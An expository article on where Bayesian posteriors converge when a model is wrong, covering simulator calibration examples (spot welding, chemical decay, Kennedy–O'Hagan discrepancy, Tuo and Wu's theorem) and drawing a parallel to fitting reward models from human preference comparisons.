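# Does Bayesian inference under a wrong model have a single target? From simulator calibration to learned reward functions

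## Calibration, reward learning and the question of a single target

Calibration means estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observations of the real system. A simulator, or computer model, is a function of known inputs x and unknown parameters θ that predicts those observations. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) lists climate science, cardiology, drug response and hydrology among the fields that rely on calibration. In statistics, the word also has an unrelated meaning, which is that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance.

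Most simulators are wrong somewhere, so no setting of their parameters reproduces reality. Calibration still returns parameter values. For physical simulators, statisticians have proved a good deal about which values calibration approaches as observations accumulate, and about whether analysts with different priors would approach the same ones. Similar questions come up in reward learning, where the unknown is what a person wants and the simulator is a formula for how wants lead to choices. Developers of language models fit such formulas to human judgements, then train the models to score well under the resulting reward function.

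### A weld and its simulator

Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, illustrate the problem with resistance spot welding. Two copper electrodes press two metal sheets together under a load and pass a current through them. The heat melts the metal where the sheets meet, and the metal cools into a "nugget" whose size is a good measure of the weld's strength. The engineer sets the load and the current. The finite-element simulator also requires a value for the contact resistance between the sheets, which nobody can measure during the experiment, so contact resistance is the calibration parameter.

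The case comes from *A Framework for Validation of Computer Models* (Bayarri, Berger and colleagues, 2005). Resistance in the simulator depends on an unknown multiplier, θ, and the modellers knew only that it lay between 0.8 and 8.0. Each run took thirty minutes, and 17 of the 52 runs produced no meaningful result. The laboratory made ten welds at each of twelve combinations of load, current and sheet thickness. At the lowest load and current, the ten weld nuggets in 1 mm sheet ranged from 4.80 to 5.40 mm across, so the laboratory data were also noisy.

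A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses beliefs held before seeing the welds. Here it could be an even spread from 0.8 to 8.0. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed diameters y if θ were the right value. Suppose each diameter equals the simulator's prediction f(xᵢ, θ) plus normally distributed measurement error with variance σ². Then

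p(y | θ) ∝ exp( −Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))² / 2σ² ),

and a value of θ loses plausibility as its squared prediction errors grow. Multiplying likelihood by prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the analyst's distribution over θ after seeing the data. The target of the method is whatever the posterior approaches as data grow without limit, which may be one value or may be a whole distribution.

A model is misspecified when no value of θ makes its distribution of the data the true one. An obvious possible source of misspecification in the welding simulator is its piecewise-linear approximation to the way aluminium deforms under stress, because the modeller could not say how inaccurate it was. Sheet thickness may be another source. Bayarri and colleagues obtained a posterior with a mean of 3.28 and a long right tail, which they attributed to pooling data from two thicknesses, each with its own best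 θ. If they are right, the single constant that the analysis sought does not exist. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe incompatible estimates as a general symptom of misspecification, which may appear when a simulator is calibrated to data from different experimental conditions.

### What unlimited data could settle

Identification separates parameters that are uncertain only because data are scarce from those that would remain uncertain with any amount of data. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines two parameter values as observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A quantity is identified if it takes the same value at any two equivalent parameter values, so that the full distribution of the data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely. If several parameter values are compatible with that distribution and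 those assumptions, they form the identified set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates identification from finite-sample uncertainty by supposing that the analyst already knows the distribution from which the data come.

Assumptions do much of the work here. Suppose the engineer admits that the simulator is imperfect and writes

diameter = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error,

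where the discrepancy δ, the difference between reality and the simulator at a given θ, is a further unknown (Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a model of this kind in 2001). Pick any θ, say 2. Let δ(x) be whatever remains after subtracting f(x, 2) from the true mean diameter, and the equation holds exactly. The same trick works for θ = 7. As Tuo and Wu point out, an analyst who knew both the physical system and the simulator perfectly would still be unable to recover the pair (θ, δ). With no restriction on δ, the identified set is the entire range from 0.8 to 8.0.

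Two analyses of the same 2 mm welds in Xie and Xu's (2018) *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* show how much this matters in practice. With a Kennedy–O'Hagan-type discrepancy, the posterior mean for θ was 4.13 and the 95% interval ran from 1.60 to 7.16, more than three-quarters of the range the modellers started with. In the second analysis, Xie and Xu defined θ in advance as the value that minimises the simulator's squared prediction error averaged over the inputs. The mean was then 4.39 and the interval ran from 4.18 to 4.51. They count the narrower interval as a success, and for that definition it is. But the interval describes how precisely the data determine the best-predicting θ, and it could be just as narrow if the physical contact resistance corresponded to a quite different value.

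### Rewards and choices

A reward function scores outcomes or actions and is meant to represent what a person wants. Nobody observes it directly, so an analyst has to infer it from behaviour or stated preferences. This requires a choice model, which is an assumed rule linking the reward function to what the person does or says.

The most familiar application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Annotators see a prompt and two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score, to many such comparisons. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

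The usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal r(A) − r(B). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 give 73% too. In general, replacing r by r + c leaves the prediction unchanged for any constant c, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, c may even differ from prompt to prompt. So the rewards themselves are not identified, while the differences between them are, provided the comparisons connect the responses in question. (Inference from a person's actions brings in further ambiguities.)

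The formula can also be wrong about people. It sets the log-odds of a preference equal to a difference in rewards, so log-odds must add along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. No reward function reproduces all three numbers, so the model is misspecified in the same sense as in the weld example. Developers still fit r by maximum likelihood. If each pair is compared equally often, unlimited data would lead to rewards that predict about 61%, 61% and 72%. All three predictions are wrong, and the strongest predicted preference is for A over C, the pair on which annotators agreed least.

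Such departures need not come from confusion or carelessness. Halpern and colleagues stress that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common judgement, although the annotators may want different things.

### A correspondence to test

Set side by side, the two problems look alike.

| | Spot welding | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | load, current, sheet thickness | a prompt and two responses |
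| Observation | nugget diameter | which response the annotator preferred |
| Assumed mechanism | the simulator | the choice model |
| Unknown | contact-resistance multiplier | reward function |
| Source of misspecification | discrepancy between simulator and metal | departures of people from the choice model |

Pooling data from annotators who want different things is much like pooling data from sheets of different thickness. In both cases the analysis yields one number where there may be two. The results statisticians have proved about calibration may also hold for reward learning, but each needs to be checked separately, because a theorem carries over only if its proof uses features that both problems share.

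One reason to expect some failures is that noise plays a different part in the two columns. In calibration, measurement error is a nuisance. Averaging ten welds at one setting removes most of it, and the simulator's output would mean the same without it. In the Bradley–Terry model, how often annotators reverse themselves, or one another, is the only evidence of how far apart two rewards are. If everyone always picked the higher-scoring response, we could learn the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. An additive δ(x) is natural for a diameter but has no equally obvious place in such a model.

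Reward learning also has far more to estimate. The weld has one unknown multiplier, and engineers could state its range beforehand. A reward model has to score every response to every prompt, and annotators will never see most of those responses.

### Three questions about the target

Discussions of misspecified models tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether there is a single target, whether it depends on the prior, and whether it is the quantity anyone wanted.

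Bayarri and colleagues give an invented example in which the true rate is known. In their simulator, a chemical starts at a concentration of 5 and decays towards zero as 5 exp(−θt). In reality 1.5 units never react, so the true curve is 3.5 exp(−1.7t) + 1.5 and the true rate is 1.7. Least squares on thirty noisy measurements, three at each of ten times, gives 0.63. More data at these times would not help, because the least-squares rate is about 0.62 even without noise. The estimate is low because a curve that decays to zero must decay slowly to stay close to one that levels off at 1.5. The example has a single target, which no prior affects and which is little more than a third of the true rate.

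When Bayarri and colleagues allowed for a discrepancy, the posterior mean rose to 1.29, with a 90% interval from 0.49 to 2.87. That interval contains 1.7, but it also covers most of their prior's range of 0 to 3. They warn against relying on such a posterior for the parameter's true value unless the simulator's bias is negligible.

Dependence on the prior can be permanent but harmless. Suppose the rewards for two responses have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and unlimited comparisons establish that r(A) − r(B) = 1. Under this prior, the average of the two rewards is independent of their difference, so the comparisons carry no information about the average. Its posterior remains normal with mean 0 and variance ½, however many annotators take part. An analyst who began with prior means of 5 would end with an average centred on 5. The two analysts' disagreement about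 the average never goes away, but it doesn't affect any of their predictions. The same kind of disagreement about contact resistance would be serious if an engineer wanted the resistance itself, perhaps to use in designing another machine.

The right target depends on the analyst's goal. Wilkinson and Lanyon distinguish calibration that seeks the true physical value of an input from calibration that seeks good predictions. Bayarri and colleagues similarly distinguish a calibration parameter, which has a true value, from a tuning parameter, which has only a best fit. This distinction can be hard to apply. Bayarri and colleagues call the multiplier in the welding simulator a tuning parameter, while Tuo and Wu call contact resistance a calibration parameter. Reward functions are at least as hard to classify. People may have stable wants that a reward function could match or fail to match, or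 a fitted reward may be only a convenient summary of their comparisons.

Developers of language models go on to optimise the reward, so their purpose is neither of these alone. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β r), rescaled to sum to one, where β sets how strongly the developer optimises the reward. A constant added to every reward cancels in the rescaling, but an error in the difference between two rewards remains. If misspecification makes one response look better than another by a spurious 0.5, the error multiplies the odds in favour of that response by 1.6 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 10.

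## What the posterior converges to when the model's error is ignored

The simplest way to calibrate a wrong simulator is to apply Bayes' rule as if the simulator were right, with no discrepancy term. In the chemical-decay example, assuming normal errors and unlimited data, the posterior would then converge to the least-squares rate of about 0.62, not the true 1.7, under almost any prior. Results going back to the 1960s explain when and why this happens.

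### Why the prior drops out

Suppose the observations X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one true distribution with density p₀. To compare two parameter values, θ and θ′, take the logarithm of their posterior odds:

log posterior odds = log [π(θ) / π(θ′)] + Σ log [p(Xᵢ | θ) / p(Xᵢ | θ′)],

where π is the prior density. The prior term stays the same however many observations arrive. The sum gains a term with each observation, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches its expected value under p₀. If that expected value is −0.01, the sum will be near −100 after 10,000 observations. An analyst who began by thinking θ a million times as plausible as θ′ has a prior term of only about 14.

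The value that wins every such comparison is the one with the highest expected log-likelihood. It is also the value that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the model,

D(θ) = E₀[log p₀(X) − log p(X | θ)],

where E₀ is an average over the true distribution. D(θ) is zero if the model at θ matches the truth and positive otherwise, and only its second term involves θ. The minimiser, θ*, is the pseudo-true value. At any other θ, the posterior density relative to the density at θ* shrinks roughly like exp(−n[D(θ) − D(θ*)]).

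For a simulator with normal errors of fixed variance, D(θ) is a constant plus a positive multiple of the mean squared gap between the simulator and the true mean response. The pseudo-true value is then the L2 projection, the θ with the smallest squared prediction error averaged over the inputs. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) obtains the same projection when the real errors have any shape, provided they have mean zero and sufficiently thin tails.

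Changing the assumed error distribution can change the target. If the analyst assumes Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal ones, the posterior converges to the fit with the smallest mean absolute error. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a constant, and 99% of her readings scatter around 0 with variance 1, while the other 1% are recording mistakes at 100. Normal errors give a target of 1, the mean of all the readings, while Laplace errors give a target of about 0.01, their median. The normal model is so sensitive to the mistakes because KL divergence penalises improbable observations heavily. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the penalty −log p grows without limit as the model's density at an observed point approaches zero.

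### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let the truth be y = x² plus normal noise with variance 1, and let the simulator predict θx with the same noise. If the inputs x fall uniformly between 0 and 1, then

D(θ) = ½ E(x² − θx)² = ½ (1/5 − θ/2 + θ²/3),

which has its minimum at θ* = E(x³)/E(x²) = (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

An analyst with the prior N(m, 1), a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, has the posterior mean (m + Σxᵢyᵢ) / (1 + Σxᵢ²). The table compares two such analysts, with Σxᵢyᵢ and Σxᵢ² set to their expectations, n/4 and n/3.

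| Observations | Posterior mean, prior N(0, 1) | Posterior mean, prior N(2, 1) | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.03 |

The prior adds m to the numerator and 1 to the denominator whatever the sample size, while the data's contributions grow in proportion to n. The analyst with the N(2, 1) prior starts out considering θ = 1 about 1.3 times as plausible as θ = 0.75. After 30 observations she rates them almost equally, and after 3,000 she favours 0.75 by a factor of about 28 trillion.

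If the inputs instead fall uniformly between 0 and 2, E(x³) becomes 2 and E(x²) becomes 4/3, so the target is 1.5, twice as large as before. The two analysts would again come to agree, this time on the new value. The target therefore depends on the design but not on the prior. If the truth were a straight line through the origin, the simulator would be correct and both designs would lead to that line's slope. But a line fitted to a curve is a compromise, and the design determines which parts of the curve count most.

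The posterior can be narrow even when the model's predictions are far from the truth. After 3,000 observations with x between 0 and 1, the 95% interval for the mean response at x = 2 runs from about 1.38 to 1.62, but the true mean there is 4.

*Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* gives a more realistic example. Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) generated artificial voltage recordings from one model of a human heart cell and calibrated a closely related model to them, estimating the strengths of eight ion currents from five beats at one beat per second. The calibrated model fit these recordings very well and closely predicted the recordings at two beats per second. But its predictions failed badly when they simulated a 75% block of one potassium current, an effect of interest in drug safety testing. Predictions from 200 posterior draws were too close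 together to tell apart by eye. Scarce data can't explain the failure, because they recovered the parameters closely when they calibrated the generating model itself to the same kind of data.

### What the theorems assume

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set, which Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. This set may contain more than one point, and it depends on the model, the true distribution and the carrier of the prior (roughly, the region to which the prior gives weight). *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

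The prior still matters, because the posterior can never converge to θ* if the prior excludes it. If an analyst in the straight-line example were sure that θ lay between 1 and 3, her posterior would concentrate at 1, the permitted value with the smallest divergence, rather than at 0.75, however much data she had. For convergence to θ* at the usual rate, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) requires a prior density that is continuous and positive around θ*. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper also covers models with infinitely many parameters, where a positive density no longer makes sense. There the prior must put enough probability on distributions whose divergence from the truth is close to the minimum, and a limit on the model's complexity replaces the simpler conditions that suffice for a few parameters.

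Both papers' main convergence results assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. The law of large numbers step in the derivation above relies on the same assumption, which fails if, for example, an experimenter uses current estimates to choose the next input. The 2012 results also require a unique minimiser, a sufficiently smooth likelihood and a way to distinguish θ* from distant parameter values as data accumulate. If the parameter set is closed and bounded and the model varies continuously with the parameters, a unique minimiser guarantees the last condition.

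*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions of earlier results when both the log-likelihood and the log-prior are concave in θ. This would suit a linear model with Laplace errors, whose log-likelihood is concave but not smooth everywhere. It helps less with most physical simulators, because predictions that are nonlinear in θ usually make the log-likelihood non-concave.

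### When two values fit equally well

To see why uniqueness matters, take observations from N(0, 1) and a model that allows only N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). This is a stripped-down version of a case that Kleijn and van der Vaart describe in their 2006 paper. Both candidates have a divergence of ½. An observation x changes the log posterior odds of N(1, 1) over N(−1, 1) by

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

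Since x averages zero, the log-odds follow a random walk without drift, and their standard deviation after n observations is 2√n.

When two candidates are equally good, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability on one of them, and chance determines which. Starting from even odds, the posterior gives one candidate a probability above 95% in about 88% of data sets after 100 observations, and in about 99% after 10,000. If the analyst keeps collecting data, the log posterior odds will return to zero again and again, so near-certainty in one candidate will eventually give way to near-certainty in the other. The prior odds only shift the starting point. Berk's 1966 paper also contains an example in which the posterior has no limiting distribution.

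With a finite number of minimisers, a weaker guarantee still holds. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that, under conditions like those for a single minimiser, the posterior concentrates near the set of minimisers. They call their own example "somewhat artificial", and an exact tie probably is. Near-ties arise more easily, and the posterior behaves much as it would under an exact tie until there are many observations. If the true mean were 0.01 instead of 0, N(1, 1) would be the unique minimiser and the log-odds would drift upwards by 0.02 per observation. After 10,000 observations the total drift would be 200, about one standard deviation of the log-odds, and the odds would still favour the wrong candidate about 16% of the time.

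Parameter values also tie when they imply the same distribution for every observation, as reward functions do when they differ only by a constant. The posterior odds between such values always equal the prior odds, whereas the prior has almost no lasting effect on the odds between N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1).

### The width of the interval

Suppose the minimiser is unique. A Bayesian analyst reports both an estimate and an interval, and misspecification affects them differently. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of D(θ) at θ* (the matrix of second derivatives if there are several parameters). This extends the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which gives the same result for correct models.

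The maximum-likelihood estimate itself varies from one data set to the next. Its covariance around θ* is approximately

V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

where J is the covariance of the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ. Statisticians call this expression the sandwich covariance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model J equals V and the expression reduces to V⁻¹/n, so a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of large data sets. In a misspecified model J and V generally differ. The posterior then has the right centre for estimating θ* but usually the wrong width.

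The simplest case is a model N(θ, 1) for data with mean zero and variance σ². The mean is the target whatever σ² is. The 95% posterior interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the target in only about 67% of data sets. If σ is ½, it contains the target more than 99.9% of the time and is twice as wide as it needs to be. Collecting more data doesn't fix the coverage, because the actual and correct widths shrink at the same rate.

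The posterior's width can be wrong even when the analyst has the noise variance right. In the straight-line example with inputs drawn at random between 0 and 2, the gap between line and curve varies with the input and acts as extra noise. This makes the standard deviation of the estimate about 12% larger than the posterior implies, so the nominal 95% interval covers 1.5 about 92% of the time. With inputs between 0 and 1, the posterior is too narrow by less than 1%.

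White's 1982 work on misspecified likelihoods made the sandwich covariance a standard tool for maximum likelihood. Müller (2013) proposed a Bayesian counterpart, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre but the sandwich covariance. A cruder remedy raises the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. This changes the posterior covariance to V⁻¹/(wn), so in the example with σ = 2, setting w to ¼ gives the right width. Jewson notes that when there are several parameters, a single w cannot in general correct all their widths, because it stretches the posterior by the same factor in every direction.

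*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the log-likelihood with −½ m(θ)ᵀ W⁻¹ m(θ) / n, where m(θ) is the sum of the scores and W estimates their covariance. Near its centre this function has curvature nVJ⁻¹V, whose inverse is the sandwich covariance. The method avoids both the normal approximation and the choice of w.

All these methods correct the width of an interval around θ*, so in the decay example they would give a reliable interval for the wrong rate.

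### When simulations replace the likelihood

Many simulators are random, and analysts can run them but can't write down the probability they give to a particular data set. Simulation-based inference estimates parameters by comparing simulated with observed data, usually through a few summary statistics such as means and variances. The likelihood results don't carry over automatically, because this method doesn't use the likelihood.

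The oldest approach is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). The analyst draws θ from the prior, simulates a data set, and accepts θ if the simulated summaries lie within a tolerance ε of the observed ones. In *Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2017), the result depends on whether any θ can reproduce the observed summaries. As the amount of data grows, the observed summaries converge to b₀ and those simulated at θ converge to b(θ). If b(θ) = b₀ for some θ, the analysis can proceed as though the model were correct, even if it is wrong in other respects. Otherwise, some distance remains between b(θ) and b₀ for every θ, so a tolerance that shrinks to zero will eventually reject almost every draw. A tolerance that shrinks to the smallest attainable distance can still produce a usable posterior, which concentrates on the θ that minimises the distance between b(θ)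 and b₀.

This minimiser need not be the KL minimiser. Suppose a simulator produces Poisson counts, whose mean and variance both equal θ, and the real counts have mean 2 and variance 6. Likelihood-based inference converges to θ = 2, the mean. ABC with the mean and variance as summaries and Euclidean distance minimises (θ − 2)² + (θ − 6)², so its target is θ = 4. If the analyst gives the squared error in the variance a tenth of the weight, the target becomes 2.36. If she drops the variance, it is 2 again. The target therefore depends on the choice of summaries and weights, which can look like computational details and are not beliefs about θ.

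Two variants of ABC can disagree even with the same summaries and the same distance. Many analysts refine the accepted draws by regression. They fit a line relating the accepted values of θ to the gap between simulated and observed summaries, then replace each draw by

θ − β (simulated summary − observed summary),

where β is the fitted slope. When the simulator can match the data, the gap shrinks towards zero and so does the correction. When it can't, the gap persists and the correction keeps moving the draws away from where the basic method put them. Frazier and colleagues proved that the two versions can concentrate on entirely different values.

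They illustrated the difference with the model N(θ, 1) and data with a true mean of 1 and a true variance ranging from 0.5 to 5. The summaries were the sample mean and variance of 100 observations, and they simulated 25,000 data sets and kept the closest 1%. The two methods agreed when the true variance was near 1. As it moved away from 1, the basic method's estimate drifted slightly, while the regression-adjusted estimate became unstable even under mild misspecification. The formula suggests that this happens because the adjustment multiplies the gap between observed and simulated variances by an estimated slope. When the true variance is 5, the simulated variances are about 4 too low, so if the estimated slope were 0.25 by chance, every draw would shift by 1.

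Regression adjustment can improve accuracy when the model is correct, which makes this failure easy to overlook. Frazier and colleagues run the method with and without the adjustment and treat a large difference between the results as a sign of misspecification. They also warn that intervals from the basic method can have any level of coverage. *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) later proposed changing the method itself, with an adjustment that gave stable estimates and good coverage of a well-defined pseudo-true value in its examples.

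Neural posterior estimation, a newer approach, trains a neural network on pairs of parameters and simulated summaries to map any summaries directly to a posterior. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews it alongside ABC. Training optimises the network's accuracy on summaries that the simulator produces. If the real summaries lie outside that range, the network has to extrapolate, and the training objective does little to determine its output. That output may then depend on the network's architecture or the details of training. More observations would not fix this if the observed summaries settled at a value the simulator cannot reach. Likelihood-based inference at least converges to the KL minimiser, which *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls a "wrong-yet-interpretable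 estimate".

Kelly and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups: summaries that are less sensitive to the simulator's faults, loss functions that replace the likelihood, and extra parameters that absorb the mismatch. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) combines a robust network with weights that focus its training near the observed summaries. In two synthetic examples and one real one, the combination was more stable and more accurate than standard methods. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove where the method converges.

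An approximation can shift the target even when the underlying model is right. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) uses a neural network, the emulator, to approximate hard-to-compute probabilities in models of how people choose among several options. With a fixed emulator, the estimates converge to the pseudo-true value, the parameter value that maximises the emulator's expected log-likelihood, and valid intervals require the sandwich covariance. If the analyst improves the emulator as the data set grows, the pseudo-true value changes with the sample size. The paper suggests finishing with a few steps on a directly simulated likelihood, which may substantially reduce the emulator's contribution to the bias but would not remove any error in the choice model.

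## How a discrepancy term makes the target depend on the prior

The best-known alternative to ignoring a simulator's error is to treat the discrepancy as another unknown with its own prior. This can make the posterior less overconfident. But even with unlimited data, the posterior for θ still depends on the prior for the discrepancy, and sometimes on the prior for θ.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

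Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted to predict physical systems, and to say how uncertain the predictions were, using simulators with unknown parameters. In its simplest form their model is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is normal measurement error with variance v. (The full version also multiplies f by an unknown constant, which Tuo and Wu count as one more element of θ.)

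The discrepancy δ needs a prior over functions, and Kennedy and O'Hagan chose a Gaussian process. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Here its mean is zero, and the covariance between δ(x) and δ(x′) is σ²Φ(x, x′). From here on, σ² is this process variance, not the variance of the measurement error, and it sets the typical size of the discrepancy. The kernel Φ sets how quickly the discrepancy can change with the input. With the exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), discrepancies at inputs 0.1 apart have correlation 0.90 if the correlation length ℓ is 1, but 0.37 if ℓ is 0.1.

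The remainder ε(x, θ) is the true response minus the simulator's output at θ. For the previous section's straight-line simulator and true curve x², it is x² − θx. As in the welding example, every θ fits perfectly if δ absorbs the remainder. The likelihood can still rank values of θ, but only by how probable the remainder is under the prior for δ.

### How the prior scores a remainder

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, gives an example with only two inputs, x = 1 and x = 2, where the true outputs are 2.3 and 3.9. The simulator is θ/4 + 2x + sin(θx), and no θ reproduces both outputs. The prior gives the two errors equal variances and a correlation of 0.75. Their joint density is then higher the smaller the value of

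ε₁² − 1.5 ε₁ε₂ + ε₂².

The errors (1, 1) score 0.5 and the errors (1, −1) score 3.5, although both pairs have a sum of squares of 2.

Least squares gives θ ≈ 0.022, where the simulator is 0.27 too low at the first input and 0.15 too high at the second. The prior's score is lowest at θ ≈ −0.108, where the simulator is too low at both inputs, by 0.43 and 0.14. The sum of squared errors is more than twice as large there, but the errors have the same sign, which a correlation of 0.75 makes much more probable.

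With n inputs the score becomes

Qₙ(θ) = ε(θ)ᵀ Φₙ⁻¹ ε(θ),

where ε(θ) lists the remainders at the n inputs and Φₙ is the matrix of kernel values between them. As the inputs fill the region of interest, Qₙ(θ) rises towards the squared native norm of the whole function ε(·, θ), provided that this is finite. The native norm is the size of a function as measured by the kernel. For the exponential kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, its square is

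‖ε‖² = ½[ε(0)² + ε(1)²] + (ℓ/2) ∫ε′(x)² dx + (1/2ℓ) ∫ε(x)² dx.

The L2 projection minimises the last integral. The middle integral penalises slope, so a small remainder that oscillates can have a larger native norm than a big one that changes slowly. The correlation length ℓ sets the relative weight of slope and size, with slope dominating when ℓ is long and size dominating when it is short.

Putting ε(x, θ) = x² − θx into this formula and minimising over θ gives the middle column of the table. The last column uses a smoother kernel, (1 + r/ℓ) exp(−r/ℓ) with r = |x − x′|. Both kernels belong to the Matérn family, a standard choice in this field. The norm of the smoother one also penalises curvature.

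| Correlation length ℓ | Minimiser, exponential kernel | Minimiser, smoother Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.023 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 1.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
| 0.01 | 0.757 | 0.765 |

The rows differ only in how the analyst describes the error. The truth and the simulator are the same in every row, and the L2 projection is always 0.75.

### Tuo and Wu's theorem

Tuo and Wu proved that calibration really does converge to such minimisers, for a simplified version of the method. They assumed that the simulator is cheap enough to count as a known function, that the physical measurements have no noise, and that the analyst has chosen the kernel but not σ². They also replaced the full posterior by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood, their equation 4.1, is then

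l(θ, σ²) = −(n/2) log σ² − ½ log |Φₙ| − Qₙ(θ) / 2σ².

Since θ appears only in Qₙ(θ), the estimate of θ minimises Qₙ whatever σ² is. Their Theorem 4.2 states that this estimate converges to θ′, the value that minimises the native norm of ε(·, θ), as the design points become dense. It requires a unique minimiser and a kernel with continuous second derivatives. It also requires every remainder to be smooth in a strong sense: for each θ there must be a function v_θ such that

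ε(x, θ) = ∫ Φ(x, t) v_θ(t) dt,

and the L2 norms of these functions must have a common bound.

The proof rests on a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Many functions pass through the n observed remainders, and the one with the smallest native norm is the kernel interpolator, ε̂ₙ. Its squared norm is exactly Qₙ(θ), and it is orthogonal to whatever it misses, so

‖ε‖² = Qₙ(θ) + ‖ε − ε̂ₙ‖².

Under the smoothness condition, the last term is at most a constant times h², where h is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest design point. The constant is the same for all θ. As h shrinks, the whole curve Qₙ(θ) therefore approaches ‖ε(·, θ)‖², and its lowest point moves to θ′. (The remainders x² − θx violate the smoothness condition at the ends of the interval, and the exponential kernel is too rough for the theorem. But Qₙ is quadratic in θ there and its coefficients converge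 anyway, so the values in the table are still the limits.)

The design matters less here than it did when the analyst ignored the error. Without noise, repeating an input adds nothing to Qₙ, and the design affects the limit only through the region it fills. The kernel, rather than the design, now determines which errors count most.

### Three codes and eleven points

To show how large the effect can be, Tuo and Wu let θ take only three values, so calibration amounts to choosing among three computer codes. The input x runs from −1 to 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²). The errors of codes 1 and 2 are the kernel's first two eigenfunctions, the shapes that account for most of the variation in draws from the Gaussian process. Each has an L2 norm of √20. The error of code 3 is sin 2πx, which has an L2 norm of 1. The design has 11 equally spaced points.

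| Code | Error | L2 norm | Penalised sum Q₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first eigenfunction | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 12.594 |
| 2 | second eigenfunction | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 57.908 |
| 3 | sin 2πx | 1 | 17,978.65 |

Maximum likelihood picks code 1. Code 3 has a smaller error than code 1 at every input, but its penalised sum is more than 1,400 times as large.

The kernel's eigenvalues explain the ranking. The squared native norm of an eigenfunction is its squared L2 norm divided by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to 2, and the first two are 1.546 and 0.398, so the first two eigenfunctions account for about 97% of the expected squared size of a draw. All the others share the remaining 3%, and a function like sin 2πx, which completes two full waves across the interval, consists mostly of those. The same formula gives a full squared norm of 20/1.546 ≈ 12.9 for code 1's error, close to the published sum, and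 20/0.398 ≈ 50.3 for code 2's. A penalised sum cannot exceed the full squared norm, so the published 57.908 for code 2 must contain some numerical error, but correcting it wouldn't change the ranking.

Estimating the kernel from the data did not solve the problem in Tuo and Wu's example. They tried the kernels exp(−φ(x − x′)²) for φ between 1 and 6, where a larger φ means a shorter correlation length. When they fixed φ above about 4, the likelihood ranked the codes correctly by L2 norm. But the highest likelihood overall belonged to code 1, the wrong code, at φ = 1. That was the edge of the range, and the likelihood seemed to keep rising for smaller φ until the matrix became too close to singular to compute.

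Whether code 1 is the wrong choice depends on its use. On its own, it predicts far worse than code 3. But Tuo and Wu acknowledge that its broad, smooth error is easier to learn from 11 points than code 3's wave-shaped error, which matters if the analyst plans to estimate the error and correct for it.

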